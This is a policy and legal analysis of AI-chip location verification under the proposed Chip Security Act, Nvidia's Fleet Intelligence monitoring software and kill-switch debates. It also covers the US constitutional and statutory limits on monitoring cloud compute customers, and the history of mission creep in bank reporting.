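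The location readings reveal little about people. If a journalist in Nairobi rents a chip in Norway, the check shows that the chip is in Norway, whoever rents it. The main exception is someone outside the United States who owns a data-center chip and keeps it at home, because the check would reveal the owner's approximate location.

The names of chip users come from records, such as the optional federal record in the Chip Security Act, which would list each exported chip's current end user. Export law ordinarily defines the end user as whoever receives and uses the goods, which for most chips would be a data center company. The record would list everyone who rents time on a chip only if Commerce defined "end user" much more broadly.

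Officials also can't learn from a chip's location who is using it. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, a Washington group that opposes the act, gives the example of a chip in a Singapore server. The chip could belong to Google's regional cloud, or a Chinese shell company could be using it to train a model, and the location would be the same. The group argues from this that tracking won't work, which goes too far, since a chip that turns up in Shenzhen has plainly been smuggled. But the example does show the main reason a government would want more than location data. If it restricts remote access as well as shipments, it needs to know who the customers are, and a timing signal can't identify them.

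### Nvidia's change of position

On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia designed for the Chinese market. A backdoor is a hidden or mandated way into a device that its user does not control. The regulator cited US lawmakers' calls for tracking in exported chips and claimed that American experts considered tracking and remote shutdown mature technologies. It published no evidence that the H20 had either capability.

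China's government had its own interests at stake, since it wants Chinese companies to buy more domestic chips and working location checks would expose smuggled chips. But its suspicion had some basis, because the Chip Security Act, as introduced that May, called for a study of ways to change how illegally acquired chips function.

Nvidia answered on 5 August with a statement titled "No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware." A kill switch lets someone other than the owner disable a chip remotely. But Nvidia accepted optional software. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund quotes it as saying that "software features, controlled by the user, are not hardware backdoors."

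Nvidia also had sales to protect. According to Transformer, the company saw backdoor rumors and tracking proposals as the same problem, because both could make foreign customers lose trust in it. That July, trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, had asked Congress to reconsider the act's "burdensome" tracking requirements. In March 2026, the association called them "new, untested, and potentially infeasible".

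Nvidia was more positive, acknowledging in 2025 that a system to send limited data, including location, would be technically feasible. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who cosponsors the act, said in November 2026 that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him, "yeah, of course we can do this." Newsroom America reports that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. Foster wants the bill to pass, but his account fits what the company had already said publicly.

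In December 2025 Nvidia introduced monitoring software that customers could choose to install. Now called Fleet Intelligence, it became generally available in May 2026. In November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*, Nvidia required it for cloud companies in the region that wanted to become official partners. Partners get Nvidia's public endorsement and preferred access to its chips, so few companies could comfortably refuse.

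On 30 November Nvidia extended the requirement to all neoclouds (newer cloud providers that mainly rent out AI chips) outside the United States. According to Voltgrid News, the software went from being optional to being a condition of purchase. Nvidia did not say when the requirement would start, which chips it would cover or what would happen to a company that declined.

No law required Nvidia to do this, but the company was under heavy political pressure. US and Singaporean authorities were investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore customer, over suspected smuggling, which Megaspeed denied. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to testify before a Senate committee three days after the announcement. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* that the company promoted the software again after his hearing.

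Customers have little bargaining power. Richard Rudometkin, an executive at the server company International Computer Concepts, which has a hub in Malaysia, called the new US rules "another hurdle". But he said his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if that helped its customers get chips, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*.

Fleet Intelligence went from optional to required in less than a year. Nvidia can still say that it has kept to its August 2025 statement, since data centers install the software themselves and it does not shut chips down. But the statement relied on the user being in control, and a neocloud that may lose its supply of chips if it removes the software has little control over it.

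### What Fleet Intelligence collects

Fleet Intelligence collects much more than location. When Nvidia announced the software, it said operators could use it to monitor power use, how busy each chip is, memory bandwidth, overheating, errors and software settings. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) reports that the software infers location from server data and communication delays.

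These readings are useful for running a data center, but they are also similar to the ones researchers use to tell training from inference. A management tool probably takes coarser readings than the current probe used in the 2026 power experiment, but long records of power use and chip activity could still show when a neocloud's customer started a large training run and how long it lasted.

The Center for AI Safety Action Fund cites this kind of monitoring to defend the Chip Security Act. It argues that if companies already accept power readings that could reveal training schedules, they can accept a check that only places a chip within 50 miles. This argument works well for a timing check on its own but poorly for making Fleet Intelligence compulsory, because the neocloud would then also have to provide the more revealing data.

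An open-source program on the data center's servers collects the readings and sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). The program works on Nvidia's Hopper chips, such as the H100, and on the newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips. On the newer two, it can also use cryptographic signatures to confirm that the hardware is genuine and its configuration is intact.

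The program can only read data, and outsiders can inspect its code to see what it sends. Both features limit what Nvidia could do secretly, but they don't stop Nvidia from openly releasing a version that collects more and requiring neoclouds to install it. Outsiders also can't tell from the code on the data center's servers what happens to the data after it reaches Nvidia.

It is less clear who may look at the data. Before the November 30 announcement, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia did not automatically receive location data from every customer using the software. Nvidia has not said whether the new requirement changes that. Accounts of BIS audits differ. Voltgrid says customers use the software to prove the identity and location of their chips, while TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* says Nvidia does the verifying. Nvidia's announcement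 does not say whether BIS will get data outside audits.

A neocloud's customers have not agreed to Nvidia's terms and have no say in the data collection, even though the readings from the chips they rent reflect their work. Nvidia could reduce this problem by separating the location check from the rest of the software, so that a neocloud could meet the anti-smuggling requirement without sending power and activity data.

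### From a location check to a kill switch

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy argues that a mandated tracking mechanism would give attackers a new way to break into chips. American and allied data centers, including military ones, use chips of the same design, so anyone who found a flaw in the mechanism could learn where sensitive systems are and, in the worst case, shut them down. If the chips supported a hospital or a power grid, people might die. Old chips might also keep the flaw for years after the manufacturer had fixed it in new ones.

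The group's position is consistent with its long opposition to encryption backdoors. It is also close to the industry, and its website publishes comments by the Cybersecurity Coalition, an alliance of technology and security companies. On the other side, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund campaigns for government action against risks from advanced AI. Whether tracking can stay limited to location depends on what the chip does when it receives a message, not on either group's interests.

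In a bare timing check, the chip signs a number and returns it. An attacker who broke the check could fake a chip's location, and one who broke into the landmark servers could steal a list of locations. Neither could stop a chip, because the check has no command to do so. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy also expects the mechanism to need extra components. Mulligan reports that the necessary hardware is already on the chips and that Nvidia would only have to update the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip. Petrie, who used to write firmware at Intel, told Mulligan he did not expect this to take much work. Any update can introduce a flaw, but Nvidia regularly issues updates for other reasons.

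The simplest kill switch is geofencing, in which a chip slows down or stops when it is outside an approved area. The chip would be programmed to work only if it had a recent signed message confirming that its location was acceptable. An attacker could stop chips in approved areas by blocking these messages, or control which chips ran anywhere in the world by stealing the signing key.

Some experts have openly proposed the kind of remote control that critics fear. A January 2024 report from the research organization RAND described chips that can do only a limited amount of computing before their license must be renewed. Mulligan suggests that geofencing could help BIS, which has too few staff to investigate every alarm, though he adds that securing it might require more extensive changes to the chips. Plan A would eventually let either government halt chips remotely.

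Supporters also point to the iPhone, which can report its location and lets its owner lock it after a theft. The iPhone shows that such functions can be safe enough for everyday use. But under geofencing, a government or a manufacturer would decide whether to lock a chip, rather than its owner.

The security objection is therefore weak against a timing check but strong against geofencing or any other remote shutdown. Moving from a timing check to remote shutdown takes substantial engineering work, but a manufacturer could deliver much of it in a software update. Whether that happens depends mainly on what the law allows and what customers accept.

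### The Clipper chip

Critics of location verification often compare it to the Clipper chip, which the Clinton administration announced in April 1993. The National Security Agency had developed the chip to encrypt telephone calls and other communications while leaving a way for the police to listen. Every chip had its own key, and two government agencies each held half of it.

During a call between two Clipper phones, each phone sent a short block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the chip's serial number and an encrypted copy of the key for that conversation. Police with legal authorization for a wiretap could read the serial number, get the two halves of the chip's key from the agencies, and use them to recover the conversation's key and listen to the call.

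In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found a flaw in the design. A receiving chip checked the access field with a 16-bit checksum, which has only 65,536 possible values. A user could try random fields until one passed the check but contained no usable key, which took about 42 minutes on average. The user then had strong encryption that the police couldn't read.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy wrongly describes this flaw as allowing unauthorized access through the backdoor. Blaze's method let users evade the police, but it did not let strangers listen to other people's calls. The fear that outsiders might steal the stored keys was a reasonable but separate objection.

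Privacy advocates, technology companies and many cryptographers opposed Clipper. Only one commercial phone used it, and the project had ended by 1996. The government had presented it as voluntary for the public, although it planned to buy Clipper phones itself and made them easier to export than other products with strong encryption.

The privacy comparison between Clipper and location checks is weak. Clipper gave the government a way to read what people said, whereas a timing check gives no access to a customer's code, data or messages and requires no agency to hold keys that would unlock them. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund is right about this difference. But it is too reassuring when it says that companies would control the whole process and notify the government only after confirming a diversion. The bill would let Commerce verify a chip's location "in a manner the Secretary determines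 appropriate" and keep its own record.

Clipper is a better comparison for evasion. It would have left ordinary users with phones the government could tap, while the people most determined to avoid the police could have done so. Location checks could likewise miss a smuggler who extracts a chip's key, while honest data centers keep answering them. Physical inspections can also be evaded. Tom's Hardware reports that US prosecutors accused people associated with the server maker Super Micro of showing inspectors dummy servers while about $2.5 billion worth of real ones went to China. Rehman, the campaigner who wants a stricter Chip Security Act, proposes random or short-notice inspections for this reason.

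Foreign customers had little reason to buy an encryption chip that the US government could unlock. Location checks could provoke some of the same distrust even if they reveal nothing about what a chip is computing, because foreign buyers have to trust that the US government won't ask for more later. China's 2025 complaint was partly self-interested, but governments friendlier to the United States might share its concern.

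### The clause on further mechanisms

The Chip Security Act's provision for further mechanisms has changed considerably since May 2025. The latest detailed text is *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Huizenga, 2026), offered on 28 June 2026 to add the act to the annual defense bill.

| | Bill of May 2025 | Amendment of June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Methods the study must examine | Protection against tampering; workload checks; ways to change how illegally acquired chips function; any other method Commerce finds appropriate | Protection against tampering; any other method Commerce finds appropriate |
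| Purpose of further mechanisms | Export compliance, preventing unauthorized use, and any national security or foreign policy objective Commerce considers appropriate | Export compliance, detecting diversion and smugglers, US technology leadership, smooth implementation and answering industry feedback |
| If Commerce finds one appropriate | Must require it | May require it |
| Kill switches | No mention | Nothing in the section directs Commerce to require one |

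The June text therefore keeps the study but drops the two items that most alarmed critics. Commerce would have to consult the public and repeat the assessment annually for three years after the first one. It would also have to analyze whether each method could introduce new vulnerabilities, and "prioritize mitigation of confidentiality and cybersecurity risk" when developing requirements.

Workload checks, which look at what a chip computes, could still return because the June text lets Commerce examine "any other method" it considers appropriate to prevent "unauthorized use, access, or exploitation" of chips. Workload checks could fit that description, especially now that BIS restricts remote use by Chinese companies. Opponents could answer that Congress deliberately removed the item on workload checks, and that the narrower list of purposes refers to detecting diversion and smuggling rather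 than controlling use.

The kill-switch clause in the Chip Security Act is weaker than supporters claim. In the June version, nothing in the section "may be construed to direct the Secretary to" require a mechanism that could hinder a chip's functionality, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". This means only that Congress is not ordering the Commerce Department to require one, although the Center for AI Safety Action Fund says the act "explicitly forbids" kill switches. The clause already appears in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), dated 15 July, about two weeks before China summoned Nvidia.

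Suppose that in 2029 Commerce required exported chips to stop working after missing several location checks. A manufacturer could sue, arguing that Congress had named kill switches and geofencing specifically to exclude them, and that stopping a chip does not verify its location. Commerce could reply that the law gives it discretion to require further mechanisms, and that declining to require something is different from forbidding it. Commerce has the stronger argument on the text alone, though a court might find the manufacturer's account of the clause's purpose persuasive.

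Congress could remove the doubt by writing that Commerce "may not require" a mechanism that disables or slows a chip, and it could write a similar ban on workload checks. Neither ban would interfere with finding smuggled chips.

As of 4 December 2026, the final text had not been released, so it was unclear whether it still included the study and the kill-switch clause. If the changes were as minimal as Eastland's sources said, Commerce will have to study further mechanisms, and the law will not ban kill switches outright.

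## What US law protects

As of 4 December 2026, no US court appears to have ruled on a law that makes cloud companies identify their customers or report how much compute they use. Lawyers have to argue from cases about bank records, hotel registers and phone locations. What the law protects depends on which data the government wants.

Suppose a medical start-up in Boston rents 2,000 H100s for a month to train a model on hospital scans. The cloud provider has the company's name and card number, and a record that it used about 1.4 million chip-hours. The provider also stores the scans, the training code and the unfinished model. The Constitution probably prevents officials from obtaining the scans without a warrant. It gives little protection to the name or the chip-hours, although a federal privacy statute gives both some protection.

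### Records in someone else's hands

The Fourth Amendment forbids unreasonable searches. Police looking for evidence of a crime usually need a warrant, which a judge issues only on probable cause. But the amendment applies only when the government conducts a search. Since 1967, courts have generally treated a government action as a search if it intrudes on a person's expectation of privacy and society accepts that expectation as reasonable.

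Two bank cases from the 1970s still govern most business records. The Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 let the Treasury require banks to record their customers' identities, copy their checks and report large cash transactions. In California Bankers Association v. Shultz (1974), the Supreme Court upheld these requirements. It reasoned that keeping records was not a search, because the government saw them only after using a subpoena or other legal process. The Court also accepted automatic reports of domestic cash transactions above $10,000, since the bank was a party to each transaction and the reports were limited. Two of the six justices in the majority warned that much broader reporting would trouble them, because a person's payments can reveal associations and beliefs.

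In United States v. Miller (1976), the Supreme Court considered whether the Fourth Amendment protects a customer's bank records. Agents investigating an illegal whiskey business had subpoenaed Mitch Miller's checks and deposit slips from his banks, and he argued that they needed a warrant. The Court disagreed because the papers were the banks' records and Miller had voluntarily given the banks the information, taking the risk that they would pass it on. Under this rule, known as the third-party doctrine, information that someone voluntarily gives to a business generally loses Fourth Amendment protection. In Smith v. Maryland (1979), the Court applied the doctrine to the telephone numbers a person dials.

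If courts applied the doctrine without limits, the start-up would have no case at all, because even its scans are on someone else's machines.

### Where the doctrine stops

The Supreme Court limited warrantless access to phone location records in Carpenter v. United States (2018). Police investigating a series of robberies had obtained a suspect's records from his wireless carriers without a warrant. The Court held that obtaining seven days of such records was a search. It reasoned that the records revealed far more than a bank deposit slip, and that people don't really choose to share them because it is hard to live without a phone.

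Eight years later, on 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court decided *Chatrie v. United States*. Police in Virginia had used a warrant to find out who was near a credit union when a man robbed it. They had Google check its stored phone locations for devices within 150 meters. Google gave them anonymous data on 19 users, then further data on nine, and finally three names, including Okello Chatrie's. Six justices agreed that this was a search, even though the data covered only two hours and Chatrie had let Google collect it. They left a lower court to decide whether the warrant was valid.

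Justice Elena Kagan's majority opinion compared the location log to emails, documents and photographs, which users reasonably regard as their own even when a company stores them. Lower courts will probably take this comparison seriously, although it is part of her reasoning and not a ruling about documents. ZwillGen's *Supreme Court Holds Geofence Warrants Are Fourth Amendment Searches* (2026), a law firm's analysis, concludes that the decision significantly extends *Carpenter*.

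The majority did not overrule Miller. Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that nobody can now say which records are protected. He pointed out that police still need no warrant for bank records, even though card payments can show that someone visited a psychiatrist or gave money to a church. He also asked about purchase and search histories. The status of cloud billing records is also unsettled, though they look more like bank records than like records of someone's movements.

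City of Los Angeles v. Patel (2015) protects the business that keeps the records. Los Angeles made hotels record each guest's name, address, vehicle and method of payment, and show the register to any police officer who asked. An owner who refused could go to jail. The Supreme Court struck down the inspection rule because it gave owners no chance to object before a neutral decision-maker. The hotels had not contested the duty to keep the register. The Court said an administrative subpoena would usually be enough for an inspection. An agency can issue one without a judge or probable cause, but the business can challenge it in court.

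In January 2019 a federal trial judge applied similar reasoning to bulk reporting. New York City had ordered Airbnb and a competitor to hand over monthly data on everyone who rented out a home through them. The judge temporarily blocked the order because the city wanted the records of all hosts without suspecting any particular host of wrongdoing. Airbnb settled with the city in 2020, and no appeals court ruled on the question.

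### Names, chip-hours and scans

Under these cases, a rule that only requires companies to keep customers' names and payment details is very likely constitutional. Under Miller, the start-up would have little basis to object if an investigator later subpoenaed its billing record.

It is harder to predict how courts would rule on routine reports to the government. A customer who challenged them would probably lose, but a provider could rely on Patel and the Airbnb ruling. The government would cite Shultz, in which the Court accepted automatic reports of a narrow class of large transactions. A report on the few customers who exceed a high compute threshold resembles those bank reports, whereas a monthly list of everyone with an account resembles New York's order. The size threshold, which does most to protect customers in practice, would therefore also make courts more likely to uphold the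 rule.

In *Compute Monitoring*, a student article in the Harvard Journal of Law & Technology, Lu (2025) expects courts to treat the amount of compute a customer bought and the provider's usage logs like the dialed numbers in *Smith*. The provider collects these figures for its own business, and they do not reveal what the customer computed. Lu also notes that several courts have refused to protect IP addresses. But several years of the login records that the 2021 order calls for can show where a person lived and worked. *Chatrie* gives customers a better argument against handing over such a history than they had when Lu wrote.

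A rule that demanded power readings from AI chips every few seconds would be easier to challenge than one that asked for a monthly total of chip-hours. In 2018 a federal appeals court considered electricity meters in Naperville, Illinois, that recorded each home's use every 15 minutes. The court held that collecting the data was a search because the pattern could show what people were doing at home. It found the search reasonable because the city wanted the data to run its grid, not to prosecute anyone. Power readings from AI chips can likewise show whether the chips are being used for training or other work, though the comparison is imperfect because a data center has less privacy than a home.

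The scans and code have much stronger protection. In 2010 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *United States v. Warshak* that police need a warrant for emails that a provider stores. Kagan's comparison in *Chatrie* supports the same result for files in the cloud. So does Justice Neil Gorsuch's separate opinion, which reaches the majority's result through property law. Gorsuch considered the location data Chatrie's property because Google's terms called it the user's own information and let users edit, export or delete it. Under that test the start-up owns its scans, but the provider probably owns its record of chip-hours.

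Lu adds that encrypting data is the digital equivalent of locking a briefcase. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in 2001 that encryption cannot create Fourth Amendment rights, because it only makes a message hard to understand, as a foreign language does. Since *Chatrie*, the start-up may not need to win that argument, because even its unencrypted documents have a good claim to protection.

### When the provider does the looking

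The Fourth Amendment restricts the government, so a provider that examines customers' files for its own reasons does not violate it. But if a law required providers to do so, courts might treat them as agents of the government. Lu draws on cases about images of child sexual abuse. Federal law requires online companies to report such images when they know about them, but not to search for them. In 2020 the Sixth Circuit relied on that difference when it ruled that Google had not acted as a government agent in scanning a customer's files.

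Lu thinks the Commerce Department's 2024 proposal did not cross this line, because it covered only training that a provider knew about. She thinks a rule that made providers search for dangerous models would cross it, because they would struggle to claim a business reason for inspections they had never carried out.

Suppose a provider's classifier flags the start-up's job as suspicious and an official opens the training data without a warrant. Appeals courts disagree about whether officials need a warrant to open an image file that software has flagged but no employee has viewed. The Ninth and Tenth Circuits required one, while the Fifth and Sixth did not. A classifier that infers a model's purpose is much less certain than software that matches a file to a known image, so the government would have a weaker argument here than in the image cases, even in the Fifth and Sixth Circuits.

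Providers might also try to get consent in their terms of service. Lu reports that courts disagree about whether users give up Fourth Amendment rights by clicking "I agree." She found no notice in Amazon's, Microsoft's or Google's terms that the company would monitor cloud customers' content for the police.

The government could also defend warrantless inspections of AI training as a safety measure, but courts would probably be reluctant to accept that defense for all cloud customers. In 1989 the Supreme Court allowed drug tests of railroad workers without a warrant because the tests served safety rather than ordinary law enforcement. Those workers had taken jobs in an industry with strict safety rules, while cloud customers come from every industry.

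### Customers abroad

Most of the rules target foreigners, who have much less protection. In United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not cover US agents' search of a Mexican citizen's homes in Mexico, because he had no voluntary connection with the United States. In 2016 the Ninth Circuit applied similar reasoning to data, ruling that the government needed no warrant to collect the emails of a foreigner abroad, even though it collected them inside the United States.

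A programmer in Brazil who rents an American server therefore probably can't object under the Fourth Amendment if officials read her records. The answer is less certain for her files, because the 2016 case concerned foreign intelligence. A foreign company with an office in the United States would have a better claim, since foreigners in the United States generally have Fourth Amendment rights. An American provider can also assert its own rights under Patel when the government demands records about foreign customers.

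Chip tracking raises fewer problems than *Chatrie* might suggest, because the location of a data-center chip doesn't show where a person goes, and the Chip Security Act covers only chips abroad, most of which foreign companies own.

### What the government can make a provider say or build

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people speak, as well as to silence them. A provider could use it to challenge requirements to write reports or create software.

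Lu begins her analysis of the reports with Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), a case about a lawyer's advertisement. Under Zauderer, the government can make a business disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information if the requirement has a reasonable purpose and is not too burdensome. She expects a rule to pass this test if it requires a customer's name, the date of a training run and the amount of compute, which the provider already knows.

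She doubts that a provider could be made to report whether a model might help with cyberattacks, as the 2024 proposal required. The provider would have to guess what the model can do and decide which uses are malicious. Courts might then apply strict scrutiny, which requires a rule to serve a compelling government interest and be narrowly tailored to it.

These are predictions, and Zauderer is an awkward fit because it concerned what a business tells the public, not what it reports confidentially to an agency. But the Ninth Circuit's 2024 ruling in X Corp. v. Bonta supports the distinction between facts and opinions. The court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report to the state how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation. A model's hacking ability is less politically charged than hate speech, so a court could still uphold the reporting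 requirement if the government published a clear technical test.

Lu's most ambitious argument is that ordering a provider to write software that defeats its own protections is compelled speech. If customers hold their own encryption keys, the provider can inspect their data only by writing such software. The argument matters because the Fourth Amendment limits what officials may search, but not what they may make a company build.

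She relies on cases in which courts treated computer code as speech. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program without an export license. In 1999 a Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him, reasoning that programmers use source code to express ideas much as mathematicians use equations. The court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case and never issued a new one, so the ruling is not binding. In Junger v. Daley (2000), a law professor wanted to post encryption source code online. The Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment covers such code but did not decide whether the export rules violated his rights.

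Apple made the compelled-speech argument in 2016, when the FBI obtained a court order requiring the company to write software to help unlock an attacker's iPhone. The FBI got into the phone another way, and no court settled the point.

Critics of this argument, including some whom Lu cites, reply that a decryption tool functions as a machine even though it is written as text. Bernstein and Junger wanted other people to read their code, whereas a provider's engineers would write the tool to open files, and perhaps nobody outside the company would read it. In 2001 another appeals court accepted part of this reasoning. It agreed that a program for copying encrypted DVDs contained speech, but upheld a ban on posting it because the ban was aimed at what the program did. Since 1994 federal law has required telephone companies to design their networks so that police can carry out wiretaps, and courts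 have not struck that down as compelled speech.

Lu answers that a cloud provider's encryption expresses its public commitment to privacy, so a forced backdoor would make the provider contradict that commitment. This argument is too broad, because a carmaker that advertises speed could use it against a law requiring speed limiters. She argues more convincingly that even if judges treated the tool as only partly speech, a backdoor into every customer's data would be much broader than the government needs to find a few dangerous models. The outcome is uncertain, and a provider would be unwise to rely on the First Amendment alone.

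Customers might have a separate First Amendment claim. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court stopped California from requiring every charity to report the names of its major donors, which the state rarely used to investigate fraud. A political group in the United States that rents a server could argue that an identity rule similarly exposes its organizers. A company that rents chips to train a model would have a weak argument.

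### The Stored Communications Act

The Stored Communications Act protects ordinary cloud records more than the Constitution does. Congress passed the act in 1986 to govern access to emails and other messages that service providers hold, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Overview of Governmental Action Under the Stored Communications Act (SCA)* (2022). The act also covers records about customers. It applies to companies that offer the public "computer storage or processing services", which describes most cloud providers.

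A covered provider may not give the government a customer's records unless officials use the right legal process or an exception applies. A subpoena is enough for basic details such as name, address and means of payment. For most other customer records, officials need a warrant or a court order supported by specific facts. The Center for Democracy & Technology believes IP login records may also require such an order or a warrant. A customer's compute total is not clearly a basic detail either, so the act may give the start-up's chip-hours more protection than the start-up's name.

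The 2024 proposal's automatic reports on foreigners' training runs would have skipped these steps. Salgado and Litt (2024), in *The Commerce Department's Stored Communications Act Problem*, objected that the reports conflicted with federal law. Both men had spent years handling such questions for the government, Robert Litt as the top lawyer for the Director of National Intelligence and Richard Salgado on computer crime at the Justice Department. Salgado later ran Google's responses to law enforcement.

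The Center for Democracy & Technology adopted their argument and considered the exceptions. The emergency exception requires an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which a training run does not normally create. The center also concluded that the exception for customer consent did not apply. It conceded that the act does not stop Commerce from making providers keep records, so it objected only to the reports.

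Commerce's best reply is that the 2021 order rests on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president require reports about the transactions it covers. The center answers that a general power can't override detailed privacy rules. The privacy statute also came later, and courts usually favor the later, more specific law when two conflict. The objection is strong, though no court has tested it.

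Commerce might try to get around the objection by requiring providers to include consent to reporting in their contracts. A court would then have to decide whether customers had really consented if they could not refuse. Congress could also create an exception in the act.

Unlike the Fourth Amendment's protection, the act's protection does not depend on nationality. In 2011 the Ninth Circuit held that it covered an Indian citizen's emails on a Microsoft server in the United States. The programmer in Brazil can therefore rely on it. But the act offers little protection against the 2026 rules, because most of the information collected under them comes from chip sellers and foreign data centers rather than from American providers' customer files in the United States.

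### Whether BIS had the authority

The dispute over the remote access rule of November 2026 is mainly about whether BIS has the legal authority to issue it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets BIS control exports and transfers of goods, software and technology. WilmerHale sees the rule as an attempt to regulate a service as well, because it restricts foreign companies that sell computing time on chips they already have.

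BIS's own record gives challengers two arguments. First, its earlier guidance put "the service of providing computational capacity" outside the export regulations. Second, BIS urged Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would let the agency restrict cloud access to chips. Congress described the bill, which has not become law, as an expansion of the agency's authority. Challengers can argue that BIS would not have needed the bill if it already had that power.

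BIS can answer that the rule requires a license for the chips, which are plainly goods. Export rules have long restricted goods according to what the buyer will do with them, and BIS regulations already treat a change in an item's use or user as a transfer. Agencies also support bills that only clarify existing law, so the bill's failure is weak evidence of what Congress meant in 2018.

BIS has the better argument when a seller is about to ship chips to a data center that will serve Chinese companies. Its position is weaker when a data center bought its chips lawfully and later takes on a Chinese customer, because the chips don't move or change owners. Federal courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of unclear statutes in 2024, which helps challengers. But Congress exempted most export control decisions from the usual procedure for suing agencies, so a company would probably have to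 show that BIS had clearly exceeded its powers, or break the rule and contest the penalty.

A victory would protect privacy only indirectly, by removing data centers' reason to ask customers who owns them. Congress could also reverse it by giving BIS the missing power. The AI Overwatch Act, part of the pending defense package, might grant some of that power, depending on its final text.

The table below assumes that an American provider holds the data in the United States and that the customer is American, unless a row says otherwise. The second column lists court rulings, most of which are not about AI, and the last two columns contain predictions.

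| Data or duty | What courts have decided | Likely outcome for a compute rule | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping names and payment details | The Supreme Court upheld this duty for banks | Lawful | High |
| Routine reports of names and payment details | The Supreme Court upheld bank reports of large cash transactions; a trial judge blocked New York's bulk demand | The Constitution probably allows narrow reports; the Stored Communications Act probably requires a subpoena | Medium |
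| Login addresses and times | Several courts have refused to protect IP addresses; *Chatrie* protects phone locations | The act requires legal process; constitutional protection for long histories is possible | Low |
| Compute totals | No direct ruling | The Constitution allows reports; the act probably requires legal process if the report names the customer | Medium |
| Detailed power and activity readings | One appeals court treated frequent readings from home meters as a search, but a reasonable one | Open | Low |
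| Provider's opinion of what a model could do | The Ninth Circuit blocked compelled reports on contested categories of speech | Open to a First Amendment challenge unless the test is clear and technical | Medium |
| Contents of a workload | The Sixth Circuit required a warrant for stored emails; *Chatrie*'s reasoning points the same way | Police need a warrant; regulators might seek a safety exception | High for police, medium for regulators |
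| Building a decryption tool | No ruling; the Apple case ended early | Open | Low |
| Records of foreigners abroad | The Supreme Court denied Fourth Amendment protection for a search in Mexico; the Ninth Circuit applied the Stored Communications Act to a foreigner's emails | Little constitutional protection, but the act still applies | Medium |

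## Whether monitoring systems outgrow their first purpose

The Constitution gives little protection to customers' names, payment details and compute totals, so Congress and federal agencies will mostly decide how far the monitoring of compute spreads. Critics predict that it will keep spreading, but this prediction is testable only if it specifies the kind of expansion. A monitoring system can expand by covering more people, collecting more data about each person, or using existing data for new purposes. Mission creep is any such expansion beyond the system's original scope.

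For example, the remote access rule of November 2026 starts at about 750 H100s. It would expand beyond its original scope if BIS later applied it to someone renting eight chips, demanded login histories as well as ownership records, or let tax inspectors search the files.

A fair test has to count systems that shrank as well as those that grew. It should also separate growth that a legislature voted for from growth that nobody decided on. Bank reporting is the main case because cloud customer verification was modeled on it and it has been running for more than fifty years.

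### Bank reports since 1970

Congress passed the Bank Secrecy Act in 1970, mainly because Americans were hiding taxable and criminal income in secret foreign accounts. The act told the Treasury to require reports that would be highly useful in criminal, tax and regulatory investigations, but it set no dollar threshold for them. The Treasury set the threshold at $10,000 in a 1972 regulation, and banks have had to report cash transactions above that amount ever since.

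The $10,000 reporting threshold has never changed. *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), a Government Accountability Office audit, calculates that $10,000 in 1972 was worth about $72,880 in 2023 dollars. If prices have risen by about 3 percent a year since then, the figure is now close to $80,000.

Banks and other firms filed 12.9 million reports of large cash transactions in fiscal year 2002 and 20.9 million in 2023. Automated systems account for some of the increase. But GAO found that if the reporting threshold had risen with inflation, at least 90 percent of the reports filed in each year since 2014 would not have been required. Most recent reports were therefore required only because the threshold stayed the same while prices rose, and no official had to justify extending the requirement to the people they cover.

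Rules based on compute thresholds can also expand in scope as chips get cheaper. If prices keep falling by 30 percent a year, the $30 million of hardware that now reaches the remote access rule's threshold will cost about $5 million in five years. The rule would then affect much smaller businesses, even if BIS left its text unchanged.

Congress and the Treasury also expanded bank reporting deliberately:

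| Year | Addition | What grew |
|---|---|---|
| 1985 | The Treasury brings casinos under the reporting rules | People covered |
| 1987 | Firms must add up related cash transactions over a business day | People covered |
| 1992 | Congress authorizes mandatory reports of suspicious transactions | Data collected |
| 2001 | The Patriot Act adds intelligence work against terrorism to the act's purposes and requires identity checks on new accounts | Uses and data |
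| 2013 | Electronic filing becomes compulsory, on a form with new fields such as gender and industry | Data collected |
| 2021 | Congress adds purposes such as tracing criminal money, and orders most small companies to report their owners | Uses and people |

Some of the added data has not been worth collecting. The cash report now has 57 fields, and FinCEN, the Treasury bureau that runs the system, says it added some of them because investigators wanted them. When GAO surveyed law enforcement agencies, about 60 percent said they rarely or never used the gender field, and about 75 percent said the same of the industry code.

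Some of the growth was a response to evasion. Customers who knew about the $10,000 threshold could split a $15,000 deposit in two, so Congress made splitting a crime in 1986, and the Treasury told banks to add the parts together. Financial firms now report more than 900,000 instances of suspected splitting a year. Bankers told GAO that some customers split a deposit only because they are uncomfortable giving personal information, and the bank must then report them as suspicious. One large bank records who is making any transaction of $500 or more, in case the day's total passes $10,000.

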